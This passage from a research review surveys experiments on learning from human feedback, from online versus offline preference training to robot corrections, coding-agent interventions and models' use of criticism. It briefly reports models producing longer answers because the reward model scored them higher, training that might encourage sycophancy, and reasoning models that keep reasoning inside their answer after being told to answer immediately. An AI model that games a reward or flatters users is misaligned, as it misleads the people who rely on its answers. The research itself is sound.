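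Each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that A beats B, and the algorithm selects the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance. If all 100 predict 50%, the variance is zero and a choice between A and B would teach the model little. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a single choice is evidence against half of the networks.

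One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them shows which reading the judge prefers. Christiano and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this method with three reward models and found that it lowered performance on some tasks.

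With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration performed as well as offline training with 200,000. Performance was measured by how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 prompts held back from training. The periodic and online methods also beat offline training, though by less. After 20,000 choices, the exploration method had made about 310 rounds of small updates, while the periodic method had not yet retrained.

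These gains depended on the reward model. When the team updated the policy from the choices without a reward model, the best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method. This is probably because a reward model can also score responses that nobody has compared, so each choice influences more of the policy's training.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match offline training on a billion labels with only a million, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation, and they ran neither experiment. They fitted a curve to each method's results:

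win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means the win rate approaches 100% faster. A billion labels is 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment, so the projection is very sensitive to b. If the gain is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, it reaches 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If b were twice as large, the projected gain would be 500-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods' win rates eventually approach 100%, but either might level off below that.

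The measured tenfold gain is better supported, but fresh choices may not account for all of it. The online and exploration methods used the nudge and trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline method used random pairs and no nudge. The team developed each method separately by trial and error, so these may have been the best settings for each, but the methods still differed in more than timing. The gap between the online and exploration methods is a better measure of the benefit of choosing which responses to compare, because their training is otherwise similar. The saving is also only in labels, and generating 16 responses to every prompt takes a lot of computing.

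A simulator made all the choices in place of people. It was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward models in training assume the same formula, so the simulated choices fit them better than real ones might. The same simulator also judged the final policies. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter models and its choices are therefore complex enough. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested with people.

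### How fresh the responses need to be

Online training is slow because it pauses before every update while the model writes new responses. In 2025, two research groups tested whether the model could write new responses less often.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared online and offline training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. One copy of the model learned while another wrote the responses, and the writing copy received the learning copy's latest weights at a fixed interval. Training was fully online if the writing copy was updated at every training step and offline if it was never updated. The researchers called anything in between semi-online.

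The experiments used maths problems and general requests. For the maths problems, a program checked the final answer, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The general requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests in which GPT-4 judges the responses.

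| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | 78.7 |
| Fully online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Fully online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

GRPO is a common online algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

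On maths, letting the writing copy fall up to 100 steps behind made no measurable difference. The scores have standard errors of more than a point, large enough to explain the small gaps among the online and semi-online results. On general requests, an interval of 10 steps did nearly as well as fully online DPO, but an interval of 100 made training unstable. That run used only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 steps. Offline training scored about 5 points lower on maths and 30 lower on general requests, so the results support updating the writing copy infrequently much more than training on a fixed dataset.

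Training on fresh responses did not preserve abilities that the reward failed to measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model online on general requests alone, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on general requests and maths problems together raised it to 57.3%. The model also tended to write longer answers to general requests, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. All these results come from one starting model.

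Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, used stored responses to match the performance of online training by making two changes to the training formula. Offline DPO normally measures the policy's progress against a reference model that never changes. The humanline version replaces the reference every few steps with a recent copy of the policy, taken just before its latest update. It also stops a token (a word or part of a word) from influencing the update if the policy makes it more than about 4.5 times, or less than 0.22 times, as probable as the reference does.

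The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues assume that people perceive a model's possible responses the way they perceive gambles for money. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false, but the training results do not depend on it.

The experiments tested the changes with Llama 3 8B Instruct and three algorithms: DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from individual good or bad responses instead of pairs. The same reward model labelled the stored and fresh responses, and every version trained on the same number of examples. The online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the ordinary offline versions. With the two changes, training on stored responses did as well as online training, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster. Most of the improvement came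 from updating the reference model, but matching online training also required the limit on individual tokens.

The maths experiments used GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Collecting responses every 64 steps, in batches 64 times as large, made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With the humanline changes, accuracy was 59.3%, the same as in fully online training. Replacing the reference model at every step caused the reward to collapse, but replacing it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

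Liu and colleagues found that stored responses gave significantly worse results when the starting model would have been unlikely to write them. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that stored data work best when they resemble the starting policy's own responses. In the least suitable quarter of Liu and colleagues' dataset, the starting model gave each token an average probability of between about 36% and 70%.

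### Do the findings conflict?

These results mostly do not conflict, because the experiments had different aims. Asghari and colleagues tried to make the best use of a limited number of judgments. The experiments in the two 2025 papers were designed to save training time, using an automatic judge that could label as many responses as needed. That judge stayed the same throughout, so both papers show that a policy can learn from somewhat outdated responses, but not that a reward model can learn from outdated judgments. The Pong agent's reward model failed because its training data was outdated, coming from before the agent could play.

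The 2025 papers report conflicting results on maths. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the writing copy every 100 steps without hurting performance, while Liu and colleagues found that an interval of 64 steps did significant harm unless they changed the training formula. The difference in algorithms probably explains much of this conflict. Lanchantin and colleagues got their 100-step result with DPO, which was designed to learn from any stored pair. GRPO is normally used with responses from the current policy, and they used it only in that way. The models also differed in size and family.

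Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy learning is fundamentally necessary, but *Humanline* is evidence against the strict version of that claim. Tang's team kept the reference model fixed in all their main comparisons, so they did not test updating it, the change that helped most in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Tang's team also noted that better data generation could make offline methods more competitive.

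The experiments provide good evidence against using the standard offline formula to train a policy on responses unlike its own, but much weaker evidence for updating at every step. None of them shows how long a live product could safely wait between updates, because a training step does not correspond to any fixed amount of time. A later section covers Cursor's reasons for keeping its data on-policy.

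### The judges were not users

Anthropic's crowdworkers were the most like real users. They thought of their own requests and judged the responses during the conversation, but they were paid to do this and did not necessarily need the answers. The other language-model experiments relied on reward models, simulated choices or answer checkers.

Some of these studies used data from users but left out the users' reactions. WildChat records what people wrote after each of ChatGPT's answers, but Lanchantin and colleagues took only the opening requests. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, but Tang and colleagues replaced those votes with the large model's labels. Using one consistent judge made their experiment cleaner but removed any information specific to the person asking.

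Asghari and colleagues' loop would work differently with real users because they normally see only one response. The simulator also applies the same preferences every time, whereas two people can want different answers to the same question. A reward model that gives each response a single score would average their preferences.

All these experiments test timing. Testing whether users' reactions are more useful for training than annotators' judgments would require collecting both kinds of feedback on the same responses and training a separate model on each, with the same update interval.

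## Experiments with people who correct an agent as it acts

Most experiments in which people correct a system as it works come from games and robotics, where a person can see a wrong move as it happens. They include human reactions, which were largely missing from the comparisons of language models. But few compare live corrections with an equal amount of stored feedback, so each result has to be checked for other explanations, especially that the corrected system had more data.

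### Pressing a button while the agent moves

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, trained an agent on feedback that people gave while it followed their instructions. They used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a 3D landscape and collect matching sets of cards. A person played the leader and typed instructions to the agent, which played the follower. The follower sees only part of the landscape and can step forward or back, turn, or stop. The leader could press a positive or negative button at any moment. A third button ended a hopeless attempt and counted as negative feedback.

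By the time a person reacts to an action and presses a button, the agent may have started its next action. Suhr and Artzi therefore subtract 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and assign the press to the action under way at the adjusted time. Suppose the agent starts turning left at 10.0 seconds and steps forward at 10.7. A negative press at 10.8 seconds counts as 10.6, so it applies to the turn. If several presses fall on one action, the majority decides whether its reward is +1 or −1, and a tie gives no reward.

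Only about 63% of actions received a reward in this way. People may wait to see where the agent is heading before they judge it, so Suhr and Artzi gave an action without a reward the same reward as the next rated action, if there was one within eight steps. This raised the share of actions with a reward to about 82%. They checked the feedback on 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of rewards were wrong, and that spreading rewards to earlier actions did not increase the error rate.

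The agent learned from these rewards as a contextual bandit, meaning that it saw a situation, chose an action and received a reward for that action alone. Unlike full reinforcement learning, this method does not consider how an action affects later rewards. This simplification suits feedback from someone who judges each move. If the leader approves of a turn, training makes that turn more likely in similar situations, without calculating whether it will lead to a card six steps later.

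For an action a, taken in response to instruction x and view o, the training update is:

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o), where c = min( 1, π(a | x, o) / π_then(a | x, o) )

The last part of the update is the change in the policy's weights that would make the action more probable, and r is the reward of +1 or −1. The factor c is the action's probability now divided by its probability when the person reacted. If a bad turn had a probability of 0.5 when the leader rejected it and has a probability of 0.05 now, c is 0.1, so the rejection has a tenth of its original influence. Without this factor, negative feedback could produce ever larger updates against actions that the agent had almost stopped taking.

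Suhr and Artzi first trained their agent on 8,790 instructions from games between two people, giving every action by the human follower a reward of +1. They then let people play with the agent for a round of games, trained a new agent from scratch on all the data so far, and released that agent for the next round. People gave feedback during the games, but it could affect only the agents in later rounds.

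The main experiment ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. The players came from a pool of 108 crowdworkers. Accuracy, as judged by crowdworkers who watched replays, rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, though it began to level off after the sixth round. The share of games in which the leader agreed that the follower had completed every task rose from 27.7% to 59.8%.

Some of the improvement came from the players, who learned what the agent could do. For example, the share of instructions that named exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while instructions involving several cards became rarer. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last agents side by side in a randomised test, without telling players which one they had. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%. Training therefore accounts for about 13 points of the improvement, and changes in how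 people played account for about 4, which a simple before-and-after comparison would also have credited to the agent.

A second experiment compared feedback with demonstrations. After the same initial training, one agent received more games between two people in each round, while another received the same number of games with feedback on its own actions. Over three rounds, they performed about equally well. The two agents also learned from different kinds of information, since a button press does not show the right action. To isolate the effect of fresh feedback, the experiment would have needed a third agent that learned only from feedback on the first version of the agent.

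Feedback also made it possible to start with a much weaker agent. When the agent was first trained on about a quarter of the initial demonstrations, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% over five rounds. However, the early players had a poor experience, and only 2% of the first round's games received a positive rating. Negative feedback was useful too. By the fourth round, an agent trained without it was 76.8% accurate, compared with 81.0% for one trained on both positive and negative feedback.

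The main experiment cost $15,944, or about $4.70 a game. A game with feedback needed one person and a demonstration needed two, but the person giving feedback had to watch the agent throughout. The leaders judged responses to their own instructions and wanted to score points, so they were more like users than ordinary annotators are. However, they were paid, and they knew their feedback would train the next agent.

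### Working out what a player is building

CerealBar players had to wait for the next round to benefit from their feedback. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant that adapts during the task without changing its weights. They treated building a house in Minecraft as an assistance game. The player sees a transparent outline of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks placed so far and what the player does. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both the player and the assistant gain a point for each correct block placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

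An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm contributed only about 7% of the house, even after careful tuning. Most of its guesses early in training about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build very little. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from deciding what to do. Their network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the player will do next, which of the assistant's actions look promising, and how many points the rest of the game will bring.

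The assistant uses these predictions to plan with a version of the tree search in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go:

1. It considers an action that looks valuable or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It samples the player's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out how the building would change and estimates the points by averaging over the possible goals.
4. It continues from the new position until it reaches one that it has not yet explored, where the network estimates the value of the rest of the game.
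5. After many such simulations, it favours the action that the search selected most often.

Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that a wall block belongs in an empty position. Placing the block is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the player removes a block from the same row, the network might lower that chance to 20%. Placing the block would then be worth −0.6 points, and removing it would be worth +0.6 if the assistant had already placed it. A single correction can therefore change what the assistant does in several places.

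During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices. In simulation, the trained network built about 27% of the house whether or not it used the search to choose its actions. The search therefore mattered mainly for training the network.

That training needed far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues based the simulated player on 18 building sessions with five people and added a search so that it would build at about human speed. Participants in the later study did not train the assistant, which used their actions only as evidence about the current house.

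The study had 16 participants, who each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with an actual expert, in an order that varied between participants to balance the effect of practice. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove other blocks after they removed one or two wrong ones.

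The study does not isolate the effect of live corrections, because both AI assistants could see what the player was doing and differed in how they had learned to use that information. A direct test would give every player the same assistant but hide some players' corrections from it. The imitation assistant may also have been a weak comparison, because it trained on 10,000 simulated sessions and then on only nine with a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an RLHF version, partly because it is hard to judge a single movement, such as a step to the left, without knowing its purpose.

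This feedback takes little extra attention because players don't need to rate anything, and removing a wrong block is already part of building the house. But they have to notice the mistake, and a very active but inaccurate assistant could create more work than it saves.

### Taking over from a robot

In robotics, people often correct a robot by taking the controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, a system in which robot arms learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a panel to a car dashboard. When an arm got stuck or was heading for a position it could not recover from, an operator supervising the training steered it briefly with a 3D mouse and then let it continue.

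The intervention shows the robot what to do in a situation its own actions led to, which is the information DAgger needs. HIL-SERL keeps one store of human demonstrations and another of the robot's experience. Interventions go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so human actions make up a larger share of the training data than of the robot's running time.

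Before training, the researchers collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and use them to train a classifier to recognise when the task is complete. The robot receives a reward only for completing the task. The learning algorithm uses these rewards to estimate how valuable each action is, so the robot can drop the operator's method if another works better or faster.

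Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and the longest took six. The robots then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Robots trained to imitate the operators succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for the robots that learned from outcomes. For most tasks, the imitation method, HG-DAgger, used the same number of demonstrations and trials, and about as many live corrections. The difference therefore reflects the benefit of learning from outcomes, not of live corrections.

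To isolate the effect of the corrections, Luo and colleagues left them out and increased the number of demonstrations from about 20 to 200. The table combines this test with their imitation results for two tasks.

| Training | Memory card: success (%) | Dashboard: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 |
| Imitation with live corrections | 29 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 |
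| Reinforcement learning with live corrections | 100 | 100 |

Live corrections helped a lot when the robot also learned from outcomes, but much less when it learned only by imitation. With 100 trials per method, imitation's six-point gain on the dashboard task could be due to chance. Without corrections, the reinforcement learner never succeeded at that task, probably because it rarely or never received a reward to learn from. A correction could bring it close enough to success to start learning.

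This is good evidence that live corrections can provide something that extra stored demonstrations do not, but not that they are a better use of a person's time. If a demonstration takes about ten seconds, as Luo and colleagues assume in one estimate, the additional 180 demonstrations would take half an hour, while training with corrections took at least an hour and a half on each of these tasks. The version without corrections also kept learning from the robot's own new attempts, so the comparison tests the effect of new human help, not of new experience in general.

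The advantage did not extend to every task. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, a robot learned to flip an object in a pan with 100% success. Another learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Luo and colleagues considered live correction impractical for that task. A person has much less opportunity to steer a moving whip than to guide a memory card towards its slot.

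The share of time under human control fell as the robot improved and reached zero by the end of training. With imitation, it did not fall consistently. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific interventions. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the system then overestimates the value of its situations and can rate a bad position highly when success from there depended on the operator. They report results by task, not by operator, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on the operator's skill.

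Newer work also measures this human effort. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations of each of five real tasks, then uses live corrections. It compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on success, speed and the amount of human intervention. All three methods learn from corrections, so the comparison can show which uses them better, but not how training would turn out without them.

### Corrections and outcomes in a larger robot model

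In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used both interventions and outcomes to train a much larger system. They began with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, they trained it on more demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task, and retrained the model on the results. In some attempts, an expert operator could take over remotely to prevent or repair a mistake.

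People also labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model learned from these labels to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 300 steps, then 200 after the robot has taken 50. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions were 50 steps better than expected. This difference is called the advantage.

Training marks an action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and as negative otherwise. The robot model learns which movements, including those from failed attempts, go with each mark. When it later performs the task, its input includes the positive mark, so it produces movements like the better ones in its data.

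The system always gives human corrections the positive mark, whatever the second model predicts. It therefore treats the corrected movements as right for the situation, and learns from outcomes how good the robot's other movements were. This assumes that the expert's corrections are good, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that taking over disrupts the task. They consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not find alone, but not for refining details such as speed.

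The final model successfully made espresso and folded varied laundry more than twice as many times per hour as a version trained only on demonstrations of the task. It also failed roughly half as often. Its success rate was 90% or more on every task except varied laundry. However, the final model had all the earlier version's data plus the new attempts, outcome labels and corrections, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from live feedback and how much from having more data.

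Results on individual tasks suggest that corrections are not always necessary. The team used two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts. Completions per hour rose by 50%, and the success rate was already above 90% after the first round. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier version often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

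The team did use corrections for assembling cardboard boxes. Each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Completions per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. There was no comparison version with 960 unaided attempts per round, so it is impossible to tell how much the corrections contributed.

Amin and colleagues measure human effort by the number of attempts, rather than the number of operators or hours. If each of the 360 attempts in a round lasted ten minutes, the time limit in tests, experts would have spent 60 hours supervising each round. People also had to label outcomes and reset the scene between attempts. Experts corrected the model as it acted, but the researchers retrained it only after collecting a whole batch. They say they did this for convenience and suggest continuous updating as future work.

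### Corrections in everyday work with agents

Researchers paid people to watch the agent in CerealBar, and the robot experiments relied on operators. But people who use coding agents correct them during their own work. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with more than 229,000 user prompts. The developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes.

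*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found that people intervened less. It examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, written by GitHub's Copilot agent. Nobody intervened in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, the median was two cycles of human input and further work by the agent. The two studies count different things, since a turn is a small part of a session and a pull request covers a whole task. Some of the 58% may also be poor proposals that developers abandoned.

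After the first human intervention, the agent's next run was 20.8 steps and 8.4 minutes shorter. The correction may not be the cause, because a follow-up request may involve less work. Sohail and colleagues also found that developers sometimes had to repeat their interventions, which takes up their attention without lasting benefit if the agent does not retain the correction. Both studies are observational, so they show how often corrections are available but not how much an agent would improve by learning from them. A later section covers companies that train on whether users accept or reject code suggestions.

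People sometimes intervene even when the agent has not made a mistake. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people step in when an agent makes an error or repeats itself, but also when they realise they left something out of the request. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may think about the brand only after seeing its choice. People also take over to prevent an error they could not undo. Some prefer to stay closely involved, while others leave the agent alone.

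What an agent should learn from an interruption depends on why the user stepped in. If the agent clicks the same broken button five times, training should make that behaviour less likely for all users. If it chooses the wrong toothpaste, it should remember which brand this customer prefers, though its original choice may have been reasonable. If the user takes over as a precaution, there may be no mistake to learn from. A system that records every interruption as a failure would treat all three cases the same way.

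*LiveAsset* (2026) tries to infer the reason for each correction from the correction itself and the agent's results before and after it. The agent saves the inferred intention with requirements that it can check in later tasks. This produced better results on changed tasks than other ways of storing lessons, but the experiment used a simulated user that revealed its requirements gradually. A real person might state them less clearly, or decide it's quicker to finish the task without the agent.

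## Experiments on using corrections without retraining

The fastest ways to apply a correction are to put it in the model's context or save it to memory, since neither requires changing the weights. Both work only if the model acts on the text in its context, which it often fails to do even when the correction is right.

### What a correction adds to a second attempt

A model that revises its answer after a complaint may improve only because it has tried again. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) separates the effect of the complaint from the effect of trying again, using 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A model revised each response twice, once with the user's complaint in its context and once with only an instruction to improve the response. A stronger model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.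 Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

The benefit is less certain than these figures suggest, because the judge's verdicts on this data agreed only weakly with a person's. A second test had clearer right answers, and the judge's verdicts on it agreed well with people's. The researchers had a model plant errors in good responses to 500 difficult requests and write feedback on each error. Feedback raised the share of errors that Gemini fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that Qwen fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%.

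Both tests concern mistakes that would matter to any user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the real complaints because these reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

The team also had the judge compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred Gemini's corrected response 34% of the time. A model seems to be worse at recognising a correction that it could not have made alone. When Gemini judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the right one in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Developers who use a model as the judge, as most of the comparisons of online and offline training did, could therefore underestimate what users contribute.

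### When correct feedback does not help

Qwen failed to resolve almost half of the real complaints even after receiving them. Some of those complaints may have been vague, but *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with feedback that was close to ideal. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. It had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The nine tests covered maths, science and general knowledge, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

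Explanations helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than without them. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then accuracy levelled off. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level on AIME.

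The team used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude never solved. On the four tests they report, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using feedback that was clear and accurate, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figure includes AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it represents very few failures. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's classifications.

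On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, models often failed even to rule out rejected answers and kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. Eliminating each rejected option would have led them to the right answer by the fourth attempt. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed improved results, but they remained below the estimated maximum. The researchers found no link between models' resistance to correction and their confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, and the cause remains unknown.

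### Training a model to use criticism

Jiang and colleagues suggested that training might make models more receptive to feedback. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They changed the weights beforehand so that the model would respond better to corrections later, when its weights were fixed. Their method turns an ordinary problem into a lesson:

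1. A "student" model attempts the problem.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the lesson ends.
3. If it is wrong, a "teacher" model comments on the mistake without giving away the answer.
4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its context. If it runs out of attempts, it receives no reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of response that led to success more probable.

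The teacher can be a copy of the student with extra information in its context, such as the reference solution or the results of tests that the student cannot see, so it does not have to be a better model. In the researchers' checks, the teacher appeared to reveal the solution only about 0.3% of the time.

The team trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on a private set of maths problems, then tested it with a teacher on HardMath2, a set of difficult applied maths problems. After several rounds of feedback, Flash solved nearly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single attempt at each problem, improved Flash's use of feedback only slightly.

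For example, on one HardMath2 problem about how the solution to an equation behaves at large distances, both versions of Flash first gave an answer that shrinks to zero. The teacher questioned whether the solution had to do so. The specially trained version then tried solutions that approach other values and found the right one after a second comment. The original version repeated its answer twice, the second time without any reasoning.

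Training on maths also helped Flash use a teacher's feedback in other subjects, as the table shows. The scores are percentages.

| Test with a teacher | Original Flash | Trained on single attempts | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was about 7 points, but Linguini accounted for two thirds of the total. On ten tasks that had no teacher, such as Wordle and maze navigation, the average rose by nearly 5 points, mostly because of two tasks. The score on a code-editing test fell from 21.3 to 18.7, so better use of feedback on maths problems did not carry over to every task.

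These lessons differ from ordinary use because the teacher has the solution and a user often does not. Someone who asks for help with a proof may sense that a step is wrong without being able to say why, or may object to a step that is right. In training, the student received criticism only after a wrong answer, so it could have learned to change its answer whenever someone objects. Klissarov and colleagues say that their method might encourage sycophancy and that this needs further study. One way to test this would be to have the teacher sometimes criticise a correct answer.

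Both this experiment and *Feedback Friction* count a problem as solved once any attempt is right, which also assumes that somebody knows when to stop. A user with no answer key might reject the right answer and ask for another.

Feedback from outside may matter less once a model has learned from enough of it. In another experiment, the DeepMind team trained the student to predict the teacher's comments from the conversation alone. The student could then criticise its own attempts, which produced better results than feedback from a teacher that had the solution. A later section covers RLHI and self-distillation, which train models on real users' follow-up messages instead of a teacher's.

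### Changing the request midway

In the experiments above, the model always finished its answer before it received feedback. But people also change their minds, or notice an error in their request, while the model is still working. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested such interruptions in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They recorded each model's reasoning on maths and programming problems, cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and inserted a message.

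Some of these messages corrected the problem itself. In one programming problem, for example, a jury's scores first ranged from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y. Such updates reduced accuracy by up to 60% when they came late in the reasoning. About 80% of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with the original problem.

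After the update, the researchers inserted a short passage in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on AIME questions and programming tasks. However, every update in the experiment was correct, and the same passage might make the model accept a user's correction that was wrong.

Other messages put the model under time pressure. When asked to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, which lowered accuracy on hard problems by up to 30%. When forced to answer immediately, they often continued to reason inside the answer, such as in the comments of a program, and their answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual. All the main experiments used models with public weights, because companies do not let outsiders insert text into the reasoning of closed models.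 The most capable systems may behave differently.

Interrupting an agent adds a difficulty because the agent has already changed something outside its own text. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote 165 tasks so that the opening request was incomplete, wrong or too detailed, then sent the missing information or correction about 60% of the way through. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In one run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

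Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions when the user added a requirement, compared with 23% for Mistral Large 3. Most of the successes came within ten actions, which suggests that agents either adapt quickly or not at all. In a version with up to three messages per task, Opus completed 5% of the tasks without any messages, 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained nothing from the third message.

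Every message contained information the task required, so the benefit of more messages is unsurprising. Zou and colleagues compared their interrupted agents with agents that never received the information. Comparing the interrupted agents with agents that had it from the start would show how much success depends on when a correction arrives.

Software design may be part of the problem. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that current agents treat a task as a transaction that runs to completion on the original instructions. It proposes an open channel through which users can send revisions without stopping the agent. This would deliver corrections sooner, but the agent in the map example had already received the correction and still needed to check which of its earlier actions the correction had made wrong.

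### Saving lessons for later conversations

A correction in the context has no effect on the next conversation unless the system saves it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests a memory that turns feedback into short rules for an agent whose weights never change. GPT-5.2 plays the bank's customers, and the agent handles their requests. The agent must search about 700 documents for the bank's policies and then take the right actions in a database. A program marks a conversation as successful only if the database ends in the correct state.

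After each conversation, the agent reviews what happened and writes one rule that links a situation to an action, such as "WHEN a customer reports a lost card and a recent payment they do not recognise, THEN block the card before opening a dispute." It saves the rule in memory with a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. In later conversations, the agent decides when to search the memory, and the search looks for saved questions similar to the one it asks. The agent cannot save anything during a conversation, which prevents it from storing a confident mistake before the result is known.

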